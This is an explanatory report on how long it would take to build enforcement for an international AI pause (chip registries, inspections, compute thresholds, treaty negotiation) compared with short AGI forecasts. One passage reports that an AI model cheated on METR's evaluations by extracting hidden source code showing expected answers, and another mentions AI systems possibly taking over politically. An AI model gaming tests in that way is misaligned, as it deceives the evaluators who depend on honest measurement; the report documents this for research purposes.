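# How long it would take to build enforcement for an AI pause, compared with short AGI timelines

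## What would have to exist before an AI pause could be enforced?

An AI pause is a halt, by law or international agreement, to training AI models more capable than existing ones. People who favour a pause mostly worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, and artificial superintelligence, which would far outperform them. They fear that such systems could escape human control, help terrorists build weapons or put great power in very few hands. But a pause would forgo useful technology and give governments new surveillance powers over a private industry.

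Some forecasters expect AGI within about five years. A pause that rival states could trust would need a treaty, an official record of AI chips, inspectors and monitoring tools, and most of these do not exist. Whether they could be ready in time depends on how long each takes to build and which have to wait for others.

### Training, inference and compute

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. It usually starts with pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from huge datasets, and continues with post-training, which adapts the model to particular tasks. Inference is running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. A pause can stop large training runs and still allow inference, so that people keep the AI services they already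 use, but only as long as no existing model is dangerous to run.

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs just under 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Other chips run at different speeds, so proposals count them in H100-equivalents.

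Pause proposals focus on compute because it is the easiest ingredient of AI to police. Algorithms and data are easy to copy, while AI chips are expensive physical objects, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. The usual legal tool is a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a training run is banned or must be monitored.

Compute is a proxy for what regulators care about, which is what a model can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest treaty draft so far. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit models by their capabilities, but that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able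 to do before it is trained. They also cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year as algorithms improve, so a fixed threshold would allow more capable models every year.

### Where a pause could leak

Enforcing a threshold requires a way to find out who has crossed it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory start from the principle that any stock of chips large enough to break the agreement must be under a control regime. They divide the work into three problems: keeping monitored chips compliant, keeping new chips inside the regime, and finding hidden chips.

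Inspectors would need to verify that monitored chips, which sit in known facilities, are not running banned work. They can be on site, with tamper-proof cameras and meters on the power supply and the network. They can also rerun a sample of the declared work and check that the results match. Slow connections between groups of chips would make a large training run very inefficient but leave most inference intact. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the MIRI draft, explains that groups training one model together must exchange updates to its parameters after every step, whereas groups running inference hardly need to communicate. Scher describes this approach as early-stage research, and better methods of training across scattered sites might defeat it. The authorities can still cut the power if doubt remains after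 every method has been tried.

New chips would have to be tracked from the factory to a monitored facility. This looks feasible because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML alone builds the lithography machines used to print them, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. As a crude fallback, governments could halt production.

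Most existing chips would enter the regime because their owners declare them. Investigators would have to find the rest using sales records, satellite images, electricity use and whistleblower testimony. There is no fallback if this search fails, because nobody can switch off a facility without knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips to be the first task to fail as the compute needed for a dangerous model shrinks.

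The tasks affect one another. If every new chip goes into a monitored facility, the search for hidden chips only has to cover those that existed when the agreement began, but the search has to continue for as long as new chips leak out.

Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave out the rules, the institutions that apply them and the penalties for breaking them. They also do not model how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. That last omission matters a good deal because a pause between rivals cannot be enforced without verification, the means by which one state checks that another is keeping an agreement.

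### One complete design

The MIRI draft proposes a version of each of these parts. An Executive Council would sit at the top, with the United States and China as its two initial members, each holding a veto. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would collect declarations, coordinate monitoring and adjust the technical limits. Other states would join the agreement without necessarily gaining a seat on the Council.

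The limits on training come in bands:

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including any further training of models that predate the agreement | Banned |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Reported in advance, approved and monitored |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents | Registered and kept in a declared, monitored facility |

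The ban would immediately cover training runs of a size that developers already carry out. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models above their line. They deliberately set the line low to allow for better algorithms. For a run in the monitored band, the developer would hand over its code and give supervised access to its data, and American and Chinese inspectors, both on site, would have to approve the run in writing. Only methods on an official whitelist would be allowed.

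The figure of 16 H100-equivalents follows from the other thresholds. Sixteen H100s, working at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate they reach 10^22 FLOP in roughly a week and 10^24 in about two years. An owner of unregistered chips could therefore train a small model, but training a banned one would be impractical. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, which is why the largest sites matter most. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

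The drafters call their numbers guesses, and the variation in proposed thresholds supports that. In his talk a few months earlier, Scher put the registration threshold at eight H100-equivalents. Only four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare name a threshold for banned runs, and the three besides the drafters' own set it at 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. A thousandfold difference in the threshold changes how much has to be built, because a lower threshold catches more models and requires governments to find and monitor many more small clusters.

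The chip registry would record the location, type and number of chips in every covered cluster, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. Owners could keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but smaller clusters might have to move into shared facilities, and their owners would then use them remotely. Monitoring of new chips would begin when processors and memory are fabricated and end when the chips are installed at a declared site.

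Some inspectors would stay at declared sites, and others would carry out challenge inspections, which are visits to places where one party suspects a violation. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so as worded, the draft would let either the United States or China block a visit to its own territory. The draft relies on each country's intelligence services as an independent check. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keeps the same training limits but creates a new agency with a 15-seat council, which could approve such inspections by majority vote. That would remove the veto but bring more governments into the agreement.

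Each state would pass domestic laws to punish banned research. Penalties between states would range from extra monitoring, through the surrender of hardware and economic sanctions, to what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres.

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, because better algorithms undermine any compute threshold. Checking that restriction would involve interviews with researchers, auditors inside organisations and whistleblower protections. In the talk, Scher names it as one of the plan's weak points.

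### Which parts have to wait for others

The lead time of a part is the time from the decision to build it until it works. Different people can work on different parts at once, so the total wait is shorter than the sum of the lead times. Project planners estimate it from the critical path, the sequence of dependent parts that takes the longest to build. If a part depends on others, its lead time begins only after the last of them is finished.

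A simple registry, for example, needs a reporting law, with lead time *a*, and a secure database, with lead time *b*. Once both exist, owners need a period *c* to file their reports, so the registry works after max(*a*, *b*) + *c*. If the law takes longer than the database, building the database faster won't make the registry work any sooner, and any delay to the law will delay the registry.

The same reasoning applied to the parts of a pause gives roughly this picture:

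| Part | Work that can begin before an agreement | What the rest must wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | National reporting laws; tracing of past sales | An agreed cluster size; foreign access to check the entries |
| Tracking of new chips | Shipment records from manufacturers | Access to factories; declared sites to receive the chips |
| Inspectors | Recruitment and training | A right of entry; a list of sites |
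| Monitoring of chip use | Research on tools; installation of cameras and network limits | Known locations; methods that both sides trust |
| Penalties | National statutes | Evidence of a violation |

Much of the middle column requires no new technology. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) grade the components of a halt by technological readiness. They rate shipment tracking, data-centre inspections and the verified shutdown of chip factories as high, meaning there is no technical obstacle. They rate moving chips into declared data centres as medium. Functions built into the chips themselves, to report their location or restrict their use, rate low, meaning that even functional prototypes are lacking. These are preliminary judgements from mid-2025, and they cover only technology, so a component rated high may still need legislation.

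A low grade for a component would hold up the pause only if the pause depended on that component, and two rules in the MIRI draft reduce that dependence. Chips must be switched off where inspectors cannot verify what they are doing, and factories must stop production where nobody can track their output. Under these rules, the pause can go ahead before the monitoring tools are finished, though data centres will take longer to reopen. This would hurt the owners of the chips and everyone who uses the services that run on them, and the harm may be enough to make governments refuse the deal. Inspectors must also know where the chips are and be able to confirm that they stay off.

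There is therefore no obvious way to skip a step: an agreement must give inspectors the right to enter, and they must check the register before they can use it to identify which chips to monitor. Preparation can shorten each step. Scher and colleagues suggest that states locate their large clusters, fit out secure facilities and train staff before any agreement takes effect. They also sketch a gradual route in which the United States and China exchange confidential declarations and test verification methods together before accepting binding limits. They offer this route as a hypothetical and concede that the political will for the full agreement is missing. A government can do much of the preparation on its own, but it needs another country's consent to send inspectors into that country's data centres. Until someone has checked the other side's register, neither government can be confident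 that the other has stopped.

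## How much time do short AGI forecasts leave?

Counted from December 2026, the shortest detailed forecasts leave about a year before AI can take over AI research from people. The longest one below leaves more than twenty years before AGI. The forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, but much of the gap exists because they are predicting different events.

### The dates in months

Some of the most detailed short forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave April estimates from Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland of when an automated coder would arrive, and in August the group added odds from Brendan Halstead. In November the group turned to a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all think will probably arrive in 2027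 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

Several dates come from people who build AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives OpenAI's target date for building an AI researcher, and Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* gives the view of Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028.

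Outside the companies, Thomas Kwa described a simple forecasting model in February for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has two questions on general AI. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction).

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Months left |
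|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 | 1–12 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 12 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) | 15 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (median) | 18 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | 20 |
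| Clark, May 2026 | AI that builds its successor alone | 60% by end of 2028 | 24 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | 13–36 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030 | 37 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 (median) | 42 |
| Kwa, February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | About 2032 | 61–72 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | 70 |
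| FRI superforecasters, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 (median) | 241–252 |
| FRI experts, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 (median) | 277–288 |

Here, "mid-year" means June, and a year on its own means January to December. The forecasters have since changed the views given in the April rows. Someone who expects AI to replace the researchers in 2027 presumably expects it to replace their programmers by then.

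### Forecasts of different events

The AI Futures Project considers its automated coder milestone reached once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The superhuman AI researcher milestone is reached once the company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. The group defines AGI as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a higher bar than matching skilled people at most intellectual work.

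OpenAI describes its target more loosely, as a model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment". A model could do that while people remain essential. FRI uses a much stricter definition, under which AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in just one would delay the date. Metaculus resolves its weaker question with a short list of tests for a single system, and its stronger question adds a robotics task. The two Metaculus dates are more than four years apart, although both come from the site's users.

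An automated coder may come well before AGI because code is unusually easy to check. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and a computer can run a program and score the result within seconds. Training a model to choose research directions is harder because a choice may take months to prove good or bad. A company with unlimited free programmers would still need good ideas and chips to test them on. In August, the AI Futures Project slowed the later stages of its forecasting model for a related reason. Many software improvements have no effect until someone trains a new AI model with them.

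Nobody knows how long this second stretch, from automated coder to TED-AI, would last. Halstead sets a minimum of six months in a quarter of his simulated futures, to allow for unforeseen steps. He also sets a maximum of two, five or ten years in three quarters of them, because AI might speed up chip design and production. For a pause, the earlier milestones may matter more than AGI itself, since a company whose AI does its research might advance faster than governments could respond.

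### The conditions attached

In its August and November forecasts, the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. It explicitly adopted this assumption only in August, when it admitted that it had not been clear before and that some of its forecasters had been assuming something different. The April medians are therefore not strictly comparable with the later ones.

Assuming no slowdown is reasonable when judging whether enforcement could be ready in time, because it shows how much time is available if nothing else intervenes. It is also the assumption most likely to be wrong in a way that leaves more time. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a voluntary industry slowdown, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea. If they act on it, all these dates move later.

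FRI's condition, by contrast, makes its median earlier than it would otherwise be. The panel gives an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100, and the 2050 median covers only the cases in which it does. The panel's answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%).

A median is also a poor deadline for anything that has to be finished beforehand. If Kokotajlo's April median had correctly stated the odds, a registry that opened in June 2028 would have had an even chance of being too late. OpenAI's date is a target rather than a probability estimate, and Hassabis has acknowledged that he used some of his urgent language to get governments to take AI more seriously.

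### Which way the dates have moved

Forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier throughout 2026. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), their scenario of runaway progress, 2027 was their single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, slipped from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. That December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point.

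Three months later they reversed course and moved their forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August they moved the dates only slightly earlier. In November, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to Zvi's AI newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time*.

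Hassabis also shortened his forecast. He put AGI five to ten years off in December 2025 and around 2030 in May 2026, before settling on 2028 or 2029. Careful forecasters revise by years within a single quarter, so it is hard to rely on any particular month. Still, the 2026 revisions all move AGI earlier, which leaves less time to build enforcement.

### What the short dates rest on

Until this autumn, the main evidence was METR's time horizon. METR gives models tasks that skilled people have also done, and measures each task's difficulty by how long those people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's 2026 figures range from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

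In May 2026 METR said that measurements above sixteen hours were unreliable because its suite had too few long tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model it had tested on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

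Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, so even a perfect measurement would not give a date by itself. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, at an 80% success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

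The group therefore came to prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

*months left = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))*

Here *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift at which AI could replace the programmers, and *D* is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's August estimates were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *D* = 5. The gap is then a factor of 19, or about 4.2 doublings. Those doublings would take about 21 months, until around May 2028.

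The forecast date is sensitive to the inputs. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest a doubling time closer to 3.5 months, which gives late 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 for today's uplift gives spring 2030.

The November forecasts rest mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its central measurement was an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index had been rising by about 15 points a year and has risen by about 29 since October 2025, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026). METR estimates the ratio of the new pace to the old at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

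METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which matches the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that Lifland and colleagues fed into their forecasts. They then tried several methods:

- Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try next, gives July or September 2027.
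- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks done at each level of automation gives late 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that employees report gives mid-2028.
- Running their full model and keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw heavily on data from a single company. The February date deserves particular caution because it comes from the tail of a model that had just missed badly, and the group has not worked out why. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group's, the full model had assigned less than a 4% chance to so large a speed-up by November.

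### Reasons to expect later dates

METR has substantial doubts about the Anthropic figure. Its staff would not be surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and under other assumptions about how hard the benchmark questions are, the index alone gives 1.1 to 2.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. In informal polls, employees said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

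Anthropic's earlier publications now look like weaker evidence against a speed-up than they once did. The system card it released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September reported no sustained doubling of research speed. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the card's estimate of the speed-up as at least 1.5 times. METR's higher figure includes newer, unreleased models.

The company's August risk report also told the public that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Yet METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). In a post responding to METR's findings, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of them but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping (reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*,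 2026).

The more serious challenge to short forecasts comes from data on real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the popular forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their staff use AI. Real research tasks are messier than test questions, and models can complete only much shorter ones. The length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. If that pace continues, an automated researcher in 2027 is very unlikely.

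Naam's comparison includes little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not released comparable figures. The best evidence for and against acceleration therefore comes from different companies and different kinds of measurement. Both could be right, since models could be improving twice as fast on well-specified problems while still struggling with the vague ones that take up most of a researcher's time.

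METR's November tests fit that reading. METR's staff judged that none of the new AI evaluations designed by models were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Halstead cites some contrary evidence from P-Zero Research, whose preliminary results show Claude Opus 5 matching expert humans on research taste, but those tasks also had verifiable answers.

The 2027 forecasts depend on gains on checkable tasks carrying over into research judgement, which nobody has yet shown. 2027 is therefore a real possibility but not the best single guess. Zvi similarly thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, though he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. If he is right, an enforcement system that takes two years to build would probably arrive too late, and even one that takes a year would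 be at serious risk of doing so.

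## How long would the United States and China need to negotiate a pause?

Negotiating a pause would probably take longer than the shortest AGI timelines allow. Guest (2023), in *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, estimated that the United States and China would need about four years to sign an agreement to regulate large training runs, counting from when people in power start to take extreme AI risk seriously. Past arms-control treaties suggest that four years is reasonable, perhaps a little optimistic, for a full treaty with inspections. Countries have sometimes negotiated narrower deals in weeks.

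### Where the four years comes from

Guest, who wrote the estimate for the think tank Rethink Priorities, calls the starting point a "risk awareness moment", after which concern about extreme AI risk is high enough to make extreme precautions possible, though they may never happen. Guest thinks such a moment in only one of the two countries might be enough, because its government could offer the other concessions on unrelated matters.

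Even then, Guest puts the chance of serious negotiations at only about 40%, and that assumes a hard push from campaigners. Guest got this figure by multiplying a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would informally agree on what they wanted by a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow. The main obstacles are distrust, the loss of useful training runs, and reluctance to accept intrusive checks. Guest looked for data on how often governments conclude proposed agreements and found none, so these numbers are personal judgement.

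The four years has a firmer basis. Guest averaged the negotiating times of five groups of past agreements, giving more weight to those that seemed more relevant:

| Past agreements | Weight | Mean time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear arms control | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
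| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 |

The weighted average is 4.5 years. Guest shortened it slightly because frightened leaders should negotiate faster than the leaders in these cases did. But they might also stall to keep their options open while they learn more about the danger.

The average depends heavily on the inspection agreements and falls to 3.3 years without them. Their durations are also counted differently, from when a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty until its inspection agreement was in force, whereas the other groups' durations end at signature. Excluding them would still be a mistake, because they are the only group that consists entirely of agreements to let inspectors in, which a pause needs.

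Guest is 90% confident that the true figure lies between two and eight years, and pictures the probabilities as roughly lognormal, a curve with a long tail of slow outcomes. If four years is the median, the chance of a signature within *t* years is

*P(t) = Φ(ln(t / 4) / 0.42)*

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that serious efforts began in December 2026. The chance of a signature by mid-2028, which was Kokotajlo's April median for an automated coder, would be about 1%. It would be about 25% by the end of 2029 and about 80% by October 2032, the Metaculus date for the first general AI system. All of these apply only to worlds in which the talks eventually succeed.

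### From signature to working rules

Guest expected little delay after signature, and gave a 70% chance that within six months the agreement would be fully in force or "informally mostly followed". Governments can informally follow a deal before they ratify it, but a rival that cannot check has no reason to believe they are doing so.

The 70% is also one of the weaker numbers in the analysis. Guest had not looked at how long past verification systems took to set up, and assumed that the parties would settle the details during the talks. Guest estimated that two more months of thought could have moved the figure to anywhere from 40% to 80%. If implementation was slow, Guest expected the reasons to be that the countries did not trust each other without rigorous verification and that the verification was complicated to build, which fits the United States and China fairly well.

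A follow-up forecast, also from 2023, tried to answer the question that Guest had left open, which was whether an agreement could arrive before it stopped being useful. Its author worked through these steps:

1. **Risk awareness.** The author put the chance that American policy elites had already had their risk awareness moment at 44%, and gave a little over half for China. If it had not happened yet, there was a 60% chance of one by 2026.
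2. **Talks.** The author's own guess was one to two years, but the forecast defers to Guest's four because Guest had done more research.
3. **Oversight.** Putting it fully into practice would take another 6 to 12 months. With preparation and help from industry, proper enforcement might begin in one to three months. The author took encouragement from how soon some treaty bodies came into being, but the figures are mostly intuition.
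4. **The deadline.** The agreement would lose its point if AI no longer needed much hardware, if AI systems took over politically, or if the economy came to depend on AI so heavily that nobody dared restrict it. The author thought the last of these 60–80% likely, at around two years before "transformative AI", meaning AI that could push world economic growth above 20% a year.

The author concluded that there was at least a 40% chance of having enough time, but gave no calculation connecting the steps to that number. The estimate relies on a 2023 review of forecasts whose median date for transformative AI was 2045, and the author openly doubted the short timelines.

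If talks started in December 2026 and lasted a year, and the agreement entered into force immediately, one month of set-up would put working oversight in place in January 2028. If talks took two years, entry into force six months and set-up another year, oversight would be working in June 2030. If talks took four years, Guest's figure, and the later steps took just as long, oversight would not be working until June 2032.

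If transformative AI arrives in 2045, the economy becomes too dependent on it around 2043, and even the slowest of these estimates leaves plenty of time. If it arrives in late 2032, the deadline is late 2030. The follow-up's guesses still fit, the slowest only barely, but Guest's four years is too long. The follow-up's optimism therefore comes mostly from its AI forecast, and much less from its findings about diplomacy.

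The 40% chance of having enough time is not the chance of success, because the United States and China would also have to use that time to negotiate seriously. Guest puts the chance of serious negotiations at 40%. If the two chances are independent, the chance of both is about 16%, though this is a crude calculation from uncertain estimates.

### How long past treaties took

Seven arms-control treaties and one interim deal give a rough check on these guesses.

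| Agreement | Talks began | Signed | In force | Years to signature | Months from signature to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (all nuclear tests except underground) | 31 Oct 1958 | 5 Aug 1963 | 10 Oct 1963 | 4.8 | 2 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (spread of nuclear weapons) | 17 Aug 1965 | 1 Jul 1968 | 5 Mar 1970 | 2.9 | 20 |
| SALT I (long-range missiles and missile defences) | 17 Nov 1969 | 26 May 1972 | 3 Oct 1972 | 2.5 | 4 |
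| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 13 Jan 1993 | 29 Apr 1997 | About 13 | 51 |
| INF Treaty (ground-launched missiles of intermediate range) | 30 Nov 1981 | 8 Dec 1987 | 1 Jun 1988 | 6.0 | 6 |
| START I (long-range nuclear weapons) | 29 Jun 1982 | 31 Jul 1991 | 5 Dec 1994 | 9.1 | 40 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (all nuclear tests) | Jan 1994 | 24 Sep 1996 | Not in force | 2.7 | – |
| Interim Iran deal (uranium enrichment) | 15 Oct 2013 | 24 Nov 2013 (agreed, not signed) | 20 Jan 2014 | 0.1 | 2 |

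The starting dates are partly a matter of choice, and earlier ones would make the negotiations look slower. The date used for the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the day the United States presented a draft in Geneva, but Ireland had been promoting the idea since 1958. Chemical weapons had been on the agenda in Geneva for more than a decade before a working group took them up in 1980.

The median for the seven treaties is 4.8 years from first talks to signature, and none took less than two and a half. That median is a little longer than Guest's estimate and much longer than the one to two years in the follow-up. The list leaves out some successor treaties that were negotiated faster. The United States and Russia negotiated New START in just under a year in 2009 and 2010, but they could build on START I and fifteen years of experience inspecting each other's missiles, while the United States and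 China have no comparable agreement on AI.

Only three of the seven treaties were in force within six months of signature. The slower ones mostly had to wait for events outside the negotiations. The Chemical Weapons Convention could not enter into force until 180 days after the 65th ratification. The Soviet Union's breakup delayed START I because it left nuclear weapons in four countries, which all had to settle their obligations. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and the United States and China are among those that have signed but not ratified.

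The record looks better by Guest's looser standard. China announced its last nuclear test two months before it signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and has announced none since. Between 1958 and 1961, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing without a treaty while they negotiated. That halt ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing at short notice.

A pause with two main parties could avoid the long wait for ratifications. An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate for a treaty, but can make less formal agreements without it. Guest sees at least a 40% chance that an AI agreement would start as one of these less formal agreements. But a later president can drop such an agreement just as easily.

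### Why the quick deals were quick

The Partial Test Ban Treaty took nearly five years to negotiate, but the final round in Moscow took only ten days. The earlier talks had stalled over inspections. Instrument readings were not always enough to distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send teams to check suspicious tremors on Soviet soil. Early in 1963 they wanted about seven visits a year, and the Soviets offered two or three. The negotiators then left underground tests out of the treaty. Each side could detect the remaining kinds of test from outside the other's territory, so the treaty did not need on-site inspections.

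The Cuban missile crisis of the previous October had made both leaders more eager for a deal, and the Western powers had already drafted a partial ban in 1962. Negotiators reached agreement quickly by leaving out underground tests, which the nuclear powers continued for decades. China and France did not sign, and China tested its first bomb the following year.

SALT I avoided inspections in a similar way. Satellites could count missile silos, so each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The agreement on offensive weapons largely froze launchers at the numbers each side had already built or was building. It did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and both sides went on to add warheads.

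The INF Treaty shows how much the pace of negotiations depends on political will. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in November 1983, and they did not resume until March 1985. In February 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped insisting that any deal on intermediate-range missiles also restrict American missile defences. The two sides signed the treaty nine months later, and it included on-site inspections that Moscow had resisted for decades. Banning an entire class of missile also made compliance easier to check, because any such missile was a violation after the deadline for eliminating them.

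Technical preparation helped with the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. An international group of scientists had been working since 1976 on how to share earthquake data, and had run large trials before the formal talks began. The negotiators still had many disagreements to resolve, but they could build on this work when designing the monitoring network.

The interim Iran deal is the most encouraging precedent for a quick halt. Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment and stop installing new centrifuges in exchange for modest sanctions relief. Public talks with Iran's new government took six weeks, and the freeze began two months later.

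But the six weeks followed a decade of failed proposals, and American and Iranian officials had been meeting secretly since 2012. International inspectors already worked at Iran's declared sites and mainly needed to visit them more often. The six weeks produced only a stopgap, and the full agreement took another twenty months. The stopgap also restrained just one country, which was under heavy sanctions, while an AI pause would have to restrain the two strongest AI powers, both of which think they have a lot to lose.

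These cases suggest that negotiators can move fast if they freeze what already exists and can check compliance without new access. A pause on training fits the first condition but fits the second poorly, since satellite images can show a data centre but not whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Excluding whatever is hard to verify, as the test-ban negotiators did, would not work well here because the activity that is hard to verify is the training that the pause is meant to stop.

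### Amodei's ladder

Governments could start with something smaller than a pause. Dario Amodei set out four levels of international agreement in his September 2026 essay, which the Associated Press summarised in The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. They run from the most to the least feasible:

- a ban on "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI", such as producing biological weapons;
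- tests of models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body;
- a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves;
- full pacing or a pause, under which governments substantially limit the overall rate of AI development.

Amodei defends the speed limit by comparing it with Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. He argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast sacrifices little strategic advantage and could make everyone much safer.

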